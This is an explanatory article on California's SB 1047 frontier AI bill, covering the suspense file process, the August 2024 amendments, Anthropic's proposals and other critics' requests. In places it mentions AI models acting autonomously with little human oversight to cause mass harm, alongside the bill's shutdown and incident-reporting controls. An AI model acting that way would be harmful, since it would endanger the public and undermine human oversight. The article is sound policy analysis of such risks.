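# The August 2024 amendments to California's SB 1047 and the Assembly Appropriations suspense file

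## What did SB 1047 require before August 2024?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before that, in mid-August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state, sent it on with amendments that removed its planned regulator, limited when the Attorney General (the state's chief law officer) could seek penalties, and changed the legal standard developers had to meet. The version that had reached the committee, referred to here as the July text, is dated 3 July 2024.

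### Covered models and critical harm

Most duties in the July text applied only to a "covered model." Under the text in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

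No model known in mid-2024 had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, put that threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, but the $100 million cost threshold would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature changed it. If computing became cheap enough, a model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. The committee recognized this gap and left it to future legislators.

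The definition also included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. The July text set no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced only a "covered model derivative," and the original developer had to consider the risks of derivatives as well as those of the model itself.

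The privacy committee questioned whether developers could meet this requirement. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behavior. The bill held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original training effort, which on those figures is millions of times more than the amount that begins to make a difference. The committee wrote of guaranteeing safety across that range, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its answer was to let the Division revise the fine-tuning threshold too.

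The harm at issue was "critical harm," and the bar was high. The July text listed these cases:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model supplied precise instructions;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
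- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm that came from information publicly available elsewhere, or for harm done by the model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to it.

### One developer, from planning to release

Suppose a company, Larkspur, plans to train a model using 2×10^26 operations and $150 million of computing power. Under the July text, it would have had to start meeting the bill's requirements before it began training.

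Larkspur would first have to write a safety and security protocol, its plan for managing the risk that the model causes critical harm. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that Larkspur would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of such harm. The text's only definition of that phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol had to specify tests and passing results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for the possibility that someone would later modify the model or use it to build another dangerous model. Larkspur would have to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, and review it every year.

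The company would also need cybersecurity strong enough for the risks involved, including those from well-resourced attackers, and the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown." The definition of a full shutdown covered only Larkspur's training run, the model, and derivatives that Larkspur controlled, so the company did not need a way to shut down a copy that a university had downloaded. Opponents, who called the requirement a kill switch and argued that nobody would build on an open model its maker could turn off, were more alarmed than the wording justified. The protocol and the rule on release posed a harder problem for open release, because both covered derivatives that strangers might make and that Larkspur could never recall.

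The July text required developers to write a safety plan before training a model and to assess the model later. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported on 9 August that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. That description fits an earlier draft better, one that let developers exempt a model by certifying in advance that it would have no hazardous capability. The privacy committee removed the exemption in June, partly because the Chamber had pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist.

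After training the model, Larkspur would have to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, Larkspur could not release the model or use it commercially. Larkspur made that judgment itself, without needing an official's approval, and was accountable for it.

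Larkspur would send the Division a certificate of compliance, under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first releasing the model. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would then sign another every year the model stayed in use. The annual certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent them even if the company followed it. An officer who knowingly signed a false certificate risked criminal prosecution. This is presumably what the Chamber meant when it warned of criminal penalties, since the July text otherwise relied on civil lawsuits.

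If thieves copied the model's weights, the numbers set by training, Larkspur would have 72 hours to report the theft to the Division after learning of it or of facts that gave it good reason to believe it had happened. The same deadline applied if the model acted without a user's request, if important controls failed, or if someone misused the model to cause critical harm, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of such harm.

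From 1 January 2028, Larkspur would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check the company's compliance and internal controls, list any failures, and sign a report, which Larkspur would attach to its annual certificate.

Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. The definition covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days of continuous use. Both developers and cluster operators had to publish uniform prices. The bill protected employees who warned the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner about a breach or a dangerous model. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research,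 if the legislature funded it.

### Penalties, damages and injunctions

The July text of SB 1047 let courts impose three different remedies on violators, and much of the later bargaining concerned the differences between them.

A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state, like a fine, but it results from a civil lawsuit and involves no criminal conviction. It punishes the breach itself, so a law can impose one even when nobody has suffered a loss. If Larkspur had trained its model without writing a protocol, the July text would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million. For a later violation, the limit would have been 30 percent, or $45 million.

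Damages are money to compensate for a loss, and they normally go to whoever suffered it. Without a loss, there is nothing to compensate. If an attacker used Larkspur's model to wreck a power station, damages would typically cover the owner's repair bill. A court can sometimes add punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it need not involve any payment. A judge might order Larkspur to take its model offline or even delete it, but the July text allowed this only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

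The Attorney General could sue over any breach of the bill, even before harm occurred, and the Labor Commissioner could enforce some of the protections for employees. An employee could ask a court for a temporary injunction if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting a breach or a dangerous model. People injured by a covered model could not sue under the bill. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) carries, they should still, at least in theory, be able to sue the developer under existing law, including for negligence.

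### Sponsors and opponents

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organization that promotes it, not the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is tied to the nonprofit behind a widely signed 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power and was interested mainly in CalCompute and the pricing rules. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that works on AI policy. The sponsors feared most that a few companies would build models capable of causing mass casualties before anyone required them to take precautions.

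The opposition was much larger. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups that included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill separately, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which wrote on behalf of dozens of young AI companies. They all feared that the bill would hold developers responsible, under vague standards, for harm that other people did with their models, and that this would drive away startups and end the open release of advanced models.

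Some organizations took qualified positions on the bill. The Judiciary Committee's list of positions shows Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having concerns, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as willing to support it with amendments.

Legislators had so far shown little of this hostility. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, and that the two Assembly committees that examined its policy approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. On 7 August, two days after the summer recess, the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, where the committee holds costly bills until it decides them all on one day. The California State Assembly's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) gave such committees until 16 August to report bills to the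 floor, and both houses until 31 August to pass them. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains that the state constitution makes midnight on 31 August the effective deadline for nearly all bills in an even-numbered year. Because the Assembly had already amended SB 1047, the Senate would have to vote on it again by the same deadline.

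## What is the suspense file, and how did the bill get through it?

Each house of the California legislature has an appropriations committee with its own suspense file of costly bills. The Assembly's committee made its decision on SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Its chair, the Democrat Buffy Wicks, announced the result in two sentences.

### How the file works

The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, marks a bill as fiscal if it would appropriate money, substantially reduce state revenue, or substantially raise or cut state spending. Roughly 80 percent of bills go to an appropriations committee, according to Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. They arrive after policy committees approve them and before the full house votes.

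In the Assembly, a bill qualifies for the suspense file if it would cost $150,000 or more in any fiscal year, from any fund. A bill also qualifies if its main purpose is to create a task force, commission, working group, report or study. The Senate committee has a lower threshold of $50,000 for bills that draw on the General Fund, the state's main account. A majority of the members present can put a bill on the file, and a majority can take it off after two days' published notice.

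Authors usually waive their right to present a bill that is heading for the file. Members of the public can tell the Assembly committee who they are and which bills they support or oppose, but usually little more. Nobody testifies on the day the committee decides. The chair goes through the file in alphabetical order of author and announces whether each bill passes as it stands, passes with amendments, or stays in the committee. Members vote only on the bills that pass, so nobody has to go on record against a bill that is held. Bills held in 2024 died because it was the second year of a two-year session.

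The chair and the leaders of the house generally settle the results beforehand. Committee members, the minority party, staff, bill authors and lobbyists try to influence those results, and by August the governor's Department of Finance has usually taken positions on many of the bills. At the hearing, members rarely challenge the chair's recommendations, and the chair announces most votes in shorthand. On an "A roll call," every member votes yes. On a "B roll call," Democrats vote yes and Republicans vote no. On a "C roll call," which is rare, Republicans vote yes and Democrats vote no.

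An author's amendment is a change that the legislator carrying the bill has offered or accepted, while a committee amendment is one that the committee requires in order to pass the bill, whether or not the author likes it. Some bills get both. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the August hearing, Wicks passes a bill on government purchasing with its author's amendments and a further change that delays a moratorium on contracts. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because an author who fears that the chair will hold a bill has good reason to volunteer whatever changes the chair wants, and those changes then count as the author's own.

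### Secrecy and spending control

Critics usually complain that the file lets legislative leaders kill or rewrite bills without explaining why. In April 2025, CalMatters reported that the Assembly committee had just put 82 bills on its file in under two minutes. In August 2024, the two committees killed about a third of the 830 bills on their files. Of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session, only 25 died because a majority of legislators voted no.

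Corey Jackson, a Democratic member of the Assembly whose child tax credit bill had died on the suspense file, called the file "a corrupt process." When asked who was responsible, he said that in many cases legislators do not know. Other Democrats accused Newsom's administration of inflating cost estimates in 2024 to kill health care bills it disliked. The administration denied this.

Former chairs of the Assembly committee defended the process to CalMatters. Mike Gatto said the job was to weigh costs against benefits and keep the state from spending more than it had. That is a fair argument for deciding bills together, because a committee that approved them one by one could run out of money before it reached the best ones. Lorena Gonzalez rejected the charge of secrecy, saying anyone can read the committee's estimates and analyses and respond to them.

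Gonzalez also recalled, with some irritation, that policy committee chairs used to bring her lists of bills they had not felt able to kill and wanted her to kill instead. Those chairs were evidently using the file for more than controlling spending. The published analyses help outsiders only if they cover the parts of a bill that the committee is about to change.

### What SB 1047 would have cost

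SB 1047 had already been through the Senate's suspense file. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate committee voted 7 to 0 on 6 May to place it there and 5 to 0 on 16 May to pass it with amendments. On 3 July the bill went from the Assembly Judiciary Committee to Wicks's committee, which put it on its own suspense file on 7 August.

The bill belonged on the suspense file because of its expected cost, according to the staff analysis for the August hearing, which CalMatters carries. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency that would have housed the Frontier Model Division, expected the Division and the Board of Frontier Models above it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Even the lower figure was 33 times the committee's threshold.

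CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would have cost about as much. The Department of Technology expected to spend roughly $7.5 million in the first year, including $6 million for outside consultants, and $7.4 million a year after that, half of it for 16 more staff. It warned that it would struggle to hire specialists in generative AI, because private employers often paid two or three times as much. Donations and grants might have covered some of the cost. But the estimate listed only staff, consultants and training, not hardware, so a working cluster would presumably have cost far more.

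The cost of enforcement was harder to estimate. Staff thought the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, might spend from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many developers broke the law and how many cases the department brought. They gave no figure for the Labor Commissioner or the courts.

The Division, the Board and CalCompute would together cost between $12.5 million and $17.5 million in the first year. That is small for a state budget, but the timing was bad. The analysis cited a warning from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's budget adviser, that the General Fund faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years.

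Staff listed the Division's whole estimated cost as a cost to the General Fund and did not account for income from fees. The July text allowed the Division to charge fees, including one for filing a certificate of compliance, to cover its reasonable costs. Developers could in principle have paid for the office that supervised them, though the legislature would still have had to release the money each time.

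### The hearing on 15 August

Wicks opened the hearing by reminding members that money was tight and that this affected the committee's decisions. The file held 315 measures, one of which had been withdrawn. After the first bill, Wicks applied the same motion to every other bill that was going to pass, so SB 1047 did not need a separate motion.

Wicks announced that SB 1047 would pass on a B roll call with author's amendments that changed its reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the CalCompute provisions. She did not mention the changes that mattered most, which were the end of the Frontier Model Division, the limits on early penalties and the new legal standard.

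The official vote was 11 to 3. Wicks and the ten other Democrats on the committee voted yes. Three Republicans, Kate Sanchez, Diane Dixon and Tri Ta, voted no, and a fourth, Jim Patterson, did not vote. On the two policy committees, Republicans had cast only one vote against the bill, Dixon's on the Judiciary Committee, and had otherwise not voted. The three no votes in August are weak evidence that Republican opposition was hardening, because Wicks announced the party split in shorthand, without asking each member to state a vote on this bill.

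The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024) published the results in a list of 314 measures. A count of that list gives 220 passed, 124 of them with amendments, and 94 held, or three in ten. The committee held three of Wiener's twelve bills on the file. A preliminary list from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024) gives 218 passed and 96 held. It still shows as held two bills that Wicks first announced as held but corrected to passed before the hearing ended.

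### Were the changes about money?

The table lists the main August amendments beside the committee's estimates of 7 August, so readers can check which changes could have saved the state money.

| July text | Estimated cost to the state | August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division and Board | $5 million to $10 million a year | Abolished the Division, kept the Board, and gave some of the Division's work to the Government Operations Agency |
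| CalCompute | About $7.5 million in the first year and $7.4 million a year afterwards | Asked a consortium to plan the cluster, if the legislature provided money |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year | Limited penalties before harm, but gave the Attorney General developers' compliance statements and incident reports |
| Certificates signed under penalty of perjury | No separate estimate | Removed the perjury penalty |
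| "Reasonable assurance" standard | No separate estimate | Substituted "reasonable care" |

The changes to the Division and CalCompute make sense as savings, since those two items accounted for most of the cost that staff could estimate. Pluribus News' *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test* also noted that abolishing the Division would probably make the bill cheaper, and called cost a key consideration given the state's budget problems. The same day, the committee held a separate bill for an AI research hub, which may reflect reluctance to pay for new AI institutions, although the results list gives no reasons.

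Nobody knows how much the amendments saved. In analyses for the Assembly floor later that month, staff described both the cost of the Board and its regulations and the cost to the Department of Justice only as "unknown but potentially significant." Some of the Division's work had moved to the department, which would now have to keep and review developers' compliance statements as well as take developers to court.

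Money does not explain the other changes nearly as well. Replacing one legal standard with another has no obvious effect on the state budget. Limiting early penalties might have reduced lawsuits, and so the work of state lawyers and the courts, but it might also have reduced revenue from penalties, and staff had not estimated either effect. Removing the perjury penalty would have saved the state little. Extending the crime of perjury formally placed a new burden on local government, but according to the analysis, the state would not have to reimburse it.

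Wiener presented the amendments more as a response to the AI industry's concerns than as a way to save money. In a statement quoted by Pluribus News, the senator said they included several proposals from Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, and addressed the core concerns of the company and many others in the industry. The Los Angeles Times (2024) likewise described the amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. Anthropic had sent its proposals in July to Wicks, the head of the Appropriations Committee, which suggests that the company expected a budget committee to be able to change the bill's legal standards.

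Such changes were not unusual for the suspense file. On the same morning, Wicks announced amendments that set a seven-year time limit in a domestic violence bill, removed the criminal penalties from a bill on storing firearms, and exempted more kinds of meetings from a bill on what employers may say to their workers. None of these amendments was clearly a budget measure. A bill goes to the committee because of its cost, but the committee can then change any part of it.

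The amendments probably shrank CalCompute and eliminated the Frontier Model Division partly for budget reasons, while the changes to enforcement and the legal standard probably came from negotiation with the industry. Eliminating the Division may not have saved the state money, though, because the July text included a way to charge developers for it.

An outsider who read the published analysis would not have expected these changes. It estimated the cost of the Division and CalCompute, but it contained no proposed amendments and no indication that the committee was considering a different legal standard. Anyone who followed Gonzalez's advice and wrote to the committee about its estimates would have addressed only part of what was about to change.

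### From the vote to the printed bill

The committee voted on a Thursday. Wiener announced the main changes that day, but Wicks told the hearing that the official wording of most amendments would not be online until the following Monday.

On Monday 19 August, the full Assembly gave SB 1047 its second reading, the stage at which it considers a committee's amendments. It adopted them and ordered the bill reprinted. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) has almost the same entry for more than a hundred other measures that afternoon. It attributes all the changes to the Committee on Appropriations, although Wicks had described the SB 1047 amendments as the author's. The committee's results list records only "Do pass as amended." These written records therefore do not show whether Wiener offered a change freely or accepted it to get the bill out of committee.

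According to FastDemocracy (2024), the Assembly then completed another second reading of the amended bill on 20 August and amended it again on the floor on 22 August. It passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions of the bill dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, followed by the enrolled bill of 3 September. Comparing the first two shows what changed as the bill came off the suspense file, excluding the later floor amendments.

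## What did critics ask for, and how much did they get?

The printed versions of SB 1047 show what changed in August 2024, but not who wanted each change. The best evidence of who wanted what is a seven-page letter that Anthropic sent to Wicks on 23 July, with a copy to Wiener. It lists fifteen changes, six of them major, in enough detail to check against the final text. Most other critics objected in broader terms, so their influence is harder to trace.

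### Anthropic's letter

In the letter, Anthropic (2024) agreed with Wiener about the danger. The company thought AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, through misuse or by acting destructively on their own, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It also liked the idea of a safety and security protocol. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already voluntarily adopted similar policies, under which a company tests each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and takes stricter precautions once a model passes a set threshold.

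Anthropic objected to pre-harm enforcement, the Attorney General's power to seek large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol before anyone had been harmed. It argued that this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety was still a matter of original research. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, the first in the industry and less than a year old, and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. It also argued that state officials who had never built an advanced AI model might be wrong about which precautions work.

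Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division for related reasons. The office would have had to set standards in a field that had none, under a mandate the company called broad yet vague. Depending on its opinions or politics, the office might have harmed start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. In its letter, Anthropic also criticized provisions it said did little to prevent catastrophes, including uniform pricing and the requirement that cloud providers check their customers.

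Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with what it called deterrence. Anyone who spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to write and publish a protocol, but could decide what went into it. Before any harm, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Even if someone else set off a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it.

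Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier, does not test whether its model can help attack a power grid, although all its rivals do. Under Anthropic's plan, the state could not penalize Larkspur for the omission alone. If an attacker then used the model to wreck a grid, the omission would count against the company in court.

In its letter, Anthropic defended this shared liability by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. It argued that no court should blame a manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. It described the amended bill as mostly a way to clarify and strengthen existing tort law, which lets people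 sue for harm.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

### Would the proposal have gutted the bill?

Some people who worried about catastrophic AI risk thought Anthropic was asking the state to give up the most useful part of SB 1047. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a LessWrong post, goes through the company's letter request by request. Its author argued mainly that if the Attorney General could not sue a developer over a grossly inadequate testing plan, the bill would lose its main mechanism for preventing catastrophes in advance. The author conceded that nobody could say how likely the state was to use this power well, and that the state might use it to impose unjustified costs.

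The author assumed that courts would judge a protocol after a disaster, and doubted that they would do so better than the Frontier Model Division. Courts would be harder for industry to capture, but judges would not be experts in AI.

A commenter under the post made the sharper objection that a developer can lose no more than it has. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of liability gives it a good reason to be careful, but it cannot pay for $400 billion of damage. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the larger disaster by one percentage point. It would spare society $4 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $50 million, since the developer has only $5 billion to lose, so a company that cared only about liability would not pay for it.

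The commenter concluded that the law must penalize the risk itself, as it does when a nuclear plant breaks safety rules without having an accident. Liability might still work if several smaller disasters came first and frightened developers into taking care, but nobody can count on that. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would help only if insurers could price the risk accurately.

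Anthropic partly answers this in its letter by arguing that a state that requires the wrong precautions will not prevent a catastrophe either, and that developers know more than officials about how their systems fail. Anthropic also wanted to keep some enforcement before harm occurs, including the power to act against an imminent catastrophe, so "gutting" is too strong for the proposal. But the letter does not address damage too large for a developer to pay for.

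One of its selling points makes the problem worse. Anthropic wrote that honest skeptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in," though at their own peril. But to anyone who took the risks seriously, those skeptics were the developers the law most needed to reach, and their choice would endanger other people too.

Two smaller disputes concerned testing and whistleblowers. Anthropic said training could last months, so it was impractical to specify every later test in repeatable detail before starting. The post's author replied that a company unable to describe a test precisely probably could not carry it out reliably. On whistleblowers, Anthropic feared broad protections would encourage employees to leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophe. The author found it odd to let a company forbid employees from telling the Attorney General that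 they had reasonable cause to think a model dangerous, and thought it would be better to limit the damage a mistaken warning could do.

The post criticizes the letter but welcomes the removal of the pricing rules and considers the perjury clause almost irrelevant. It is unsure whether even the July text would do more good than harm. It expects that the bill with all of Anthropic's changes would have had much less effect, good or bad, and leans toward taking the risk of creating the Division.

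### What other critics wanted

Start-ups and investors had publicly opposed the bill since early summer. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter written by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the signatories complained of "vague language" that could do great damage in California. Wiener responded with a public letter accusing Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of inaccurate and inflammatory statements. He told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

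In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the investment firm a16z asked which expenses counted toward the $100 million threshold. It wanted to know whether a developer had to include earlier training runs or the cost of having people rate a model's answers, and whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to count what the original had cost. The firm argued that small teams could not afford to settle such questions and that most start-ups would leave for friendlier places.

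The July threshold was based only on computing power, so payments to people who rated a model's answers did not count. The August amendments added a separate threshold for fine-tuning, based only on the cost of the fine-tuning. But the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still does not specify whether earlier or failed training runs count.

Open-source developers publish their models for others to download and modify, so they had more to lose from the rules on what other people did with a model. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Mozilla (2024) described its talks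 with Wiener's team as open and constructive, and said the three organizations had also sent the letter to members of the Assembly and Newsom's office.

In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of think tanks and individuals objected to the bill's basic principle, arguing that it would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. They blamed the "limited duty exemption," which let developers certify a model as safe in advance. The privacy committee had already removed the exemption in June, so this complaint had lost much of its basis before the suspense file hearing.

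The best-known academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. She wrote in Fortune that the bill was well-meaning but would have significant unintended consequences for the whole country, Pluribus News reported. Li and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had both met Wiener before publicly opposing the bill, according to Maginative (2024), a technology news site.

The large companies also opposed the bill in general terms. The Markup quotes Google warning that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta warning that the bill would deter innovation. Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to download, was especially worried about open source. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, explains that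 the company was not simply sending in corrections because SB 1047 is "a really hard bill to red line and fix."

Proposing specific amendments probably helped Anthropic. Committee staff could accept, reject or adapt a proposal to delete a particular section. When critics predicted that start-ups would move to another state, staff could do little except drop the bill or guess which change might calm them.

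### Requests and outcomes

The table compares requests with the enrolled bill, which includes the floor amendments of 22 August. The requests are Anthropic's unless another name appears in brackets.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: penalties limited, injunctions still broad |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
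| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though its Board remained |
| Remove uniform pricing | Granted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused |
| Expect less precise and repeatable test plans | Partly granted: repeatable detail due before release, not before training |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has assessed it | Granted: exemption for reasonable evaluation |
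| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm," and delete the catch-all category | Refused on both counts |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Partly granted: publication added, filing kept |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly granted: contractors may rely on the developer's internal reporting process |
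| Treat fine-tuning as creating a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted: $10 million only |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly granted: deletion no longer mentioned, storage not added |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused: still 72 hours |
| Clarify which training costs count (a16z) | Partly granted, mostly before August |
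| Avoid harm to open-source development (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face) | Partly granted: small-scale fine-tuners exempt |

The legislature granted five of Anthropic's fifteen requests, partly granted six and refused four. Anthropic (2024) likewise told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original.

Counting the requests gives each one equal weight, though, and Anthropic did not get the one its argument depended on. It wanted developers to decide for themselves what their protocols contained, but the enrolled bill still lists what a protocol must cover. Anthropic had also used "reasonable care" for what a court would assess after a catastrophe, whereas the legislature made it a continuing duty that starts before training begins.

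The legislature narrowed the penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a developer that had no safety protocol or lied about one, even if no harm had occurred. Under the enrolled bill, the main civil penalty applies only when a breach causes harm or creates an imminent threat. If a developer never wrote a protocol and nothing went wrong, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to write one but could not seek that penalty.

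The fine-tuning rule gave Anthropic only part of what it asked for. For a model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's formula and the enrolled bill both set the threshold at $10 million. For a model that cost $500 million, Anthropic's formula would have raised the threshold to $50 million, while the bill keeps it at $10 million. Anyone who spent $20 million fine-tuning the larger model, using at least 3×10^25 operations, could therefore become a developer under the bill but not under Anthropic's proposal.

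The same rule was the clearest gain for open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could lower the $10 million threshold. Small teams that adapted a downloaded model would therefore never take on a developer's duties. The change did less for the developer who had released the model, who still had to consider what others might turn it into. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments did little for academic institutions or open-source communities.

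The amended bill kept the customer checks, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements. The LessWrong author thought duplication justified dropping them only if the federal rules did not depend on an executive order that the next president could cancel. *Things I Learned Making the SB-1047 Documentary*, a filmmaker's account, describes Anthropic as caught between employees who wanted to support the bill and Amazon, which disliked the checks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells cloud computing, so this is plausible, but the account gives no source.

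### Who shaped the amendments?

The news site Axios reported on Anthropic's letter on 25 July, and the San Francisco Chronicle made a copy public. Readers on LessWrong at first asked for proof that it was genuine. Wiener soon discussed the letter's proposals in public, and Anthropic referred to it in August, which confirmed that it was.

Wiener had accepted the most visible request, to drop the Frontier Model Division, well before the hearing. He said of the Division, "I am not wedded to that," in the interview *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He was also generally positive about Anthropic's proposals and expected to make more significant changes in response. The interview was published on 5 August, two days before the Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file. Wicks's committee may have wanted the Division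 gone to save money, but it did not have to force that change on him.

Wiener gave no such warning about the legal standard in the interview. He defended "reasonable assurance" against the charge that it required developers to prove a negative, saying they had to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. Asked whether the standard might be unworkable for some open models, he replied only that he had been open to hearing from critics for a year and a half. Ten days later, the phrase was being removed from the bill. Wiener also said the bill could be clearer about national security, but the final definition of critical harm contains no exclusion for military or intelligence work.

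Senator Wiener said that Anthropic and GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, had engaged in good faith in the talks, and that even Meta had been "collaborative." He counted a16z among the critics who would never propose amendments. This was one side's view of its opponents, but his description of a16z fits the broad objections that a16z published.

Calvin, who helped draft the bill, gave the fullest account of how the changes came about. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Calvin said that Wiener's office and the sponsors worked with committee staff to adopt "a good fraction" of Anthropic's changes, some in modified form. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, recorded on 19 August, Calvin said that California's budget deficit was another reason to remove the Division. Neither account gives meeting dates, identifies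 who settled the final wording, or describes Wicks's part in the talks.

Wiener credited Anthropic in a statement on 15 August but conceded that the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested" by the company. He also described them as building on earlier concessions to open-source developers. In a post the next day, reproduced by Maginative, he thanked AI developers, start-ups and academics more broadly for their feedback and did not name Anthropic.

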